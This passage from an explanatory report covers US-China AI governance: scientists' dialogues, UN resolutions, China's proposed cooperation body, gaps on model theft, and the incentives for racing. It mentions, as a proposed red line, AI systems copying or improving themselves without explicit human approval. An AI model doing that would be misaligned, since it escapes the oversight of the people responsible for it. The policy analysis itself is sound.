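Unofficial meetings have let experts discuss ideas that governments were not ready to adopt. Leading scientists from China and the West have met since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed red lines that included a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. No government has made this a binding rule. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have also run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its participants produced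 a shared glossary of terms. Work like this may have made the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons easier to draft, though the public record does not show that it did.

At the United Nations in 2024, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build up their own AI. Neither resolution is binding. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on how to govern it. These give governments a common source of evidence and a place to meet, but no power to inspect data centres.

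China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025. The proposal gave Beijing a way to offer other countries technology and a say in the rules, but placed no limit on Chinese or American frontier AI. The Trump administration has moved away from such bodies and, Stan reports, has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. An agreement to limit what the two countries build is therefore more likely to come from direct talks than from the United Nations.

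### How far the agreements limit theft or racing

The published agreements don't directly address theft. Neither September text mentions model weights, trade secrets or espionage, and the regulators' July talks on distillation in Chengdu ended without concrete commitments. A government might use the incident channel to complain about a stolen model, but the texts don't oblige the accused government to answer. The 2015 promise on cyber theft went further because it named an act that both governments agreed not to commit.

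The agreements between the United States and China do not limit how large a model either country can train, how fast it can train one, or whether it can use its models to build the next ones. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Neither that step nor China's effort to replace American chips conflicted with the agreements.

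The talks could still weaken one cause of racing if they made each government more confident that the other would hold back. In the worked example of a stag hunt, a state had to be about 68 percent sure that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. The rival's statements in favour of human control are unlikely to raise that confidence much, because a government that was secretly racing would make them too. Prompt and accurate warnings from the rival about its own failures would be better evidence, since they are embarrassing and reveal something about its laboratories. But a government could report every accident and still be building its next model as fast as it could.
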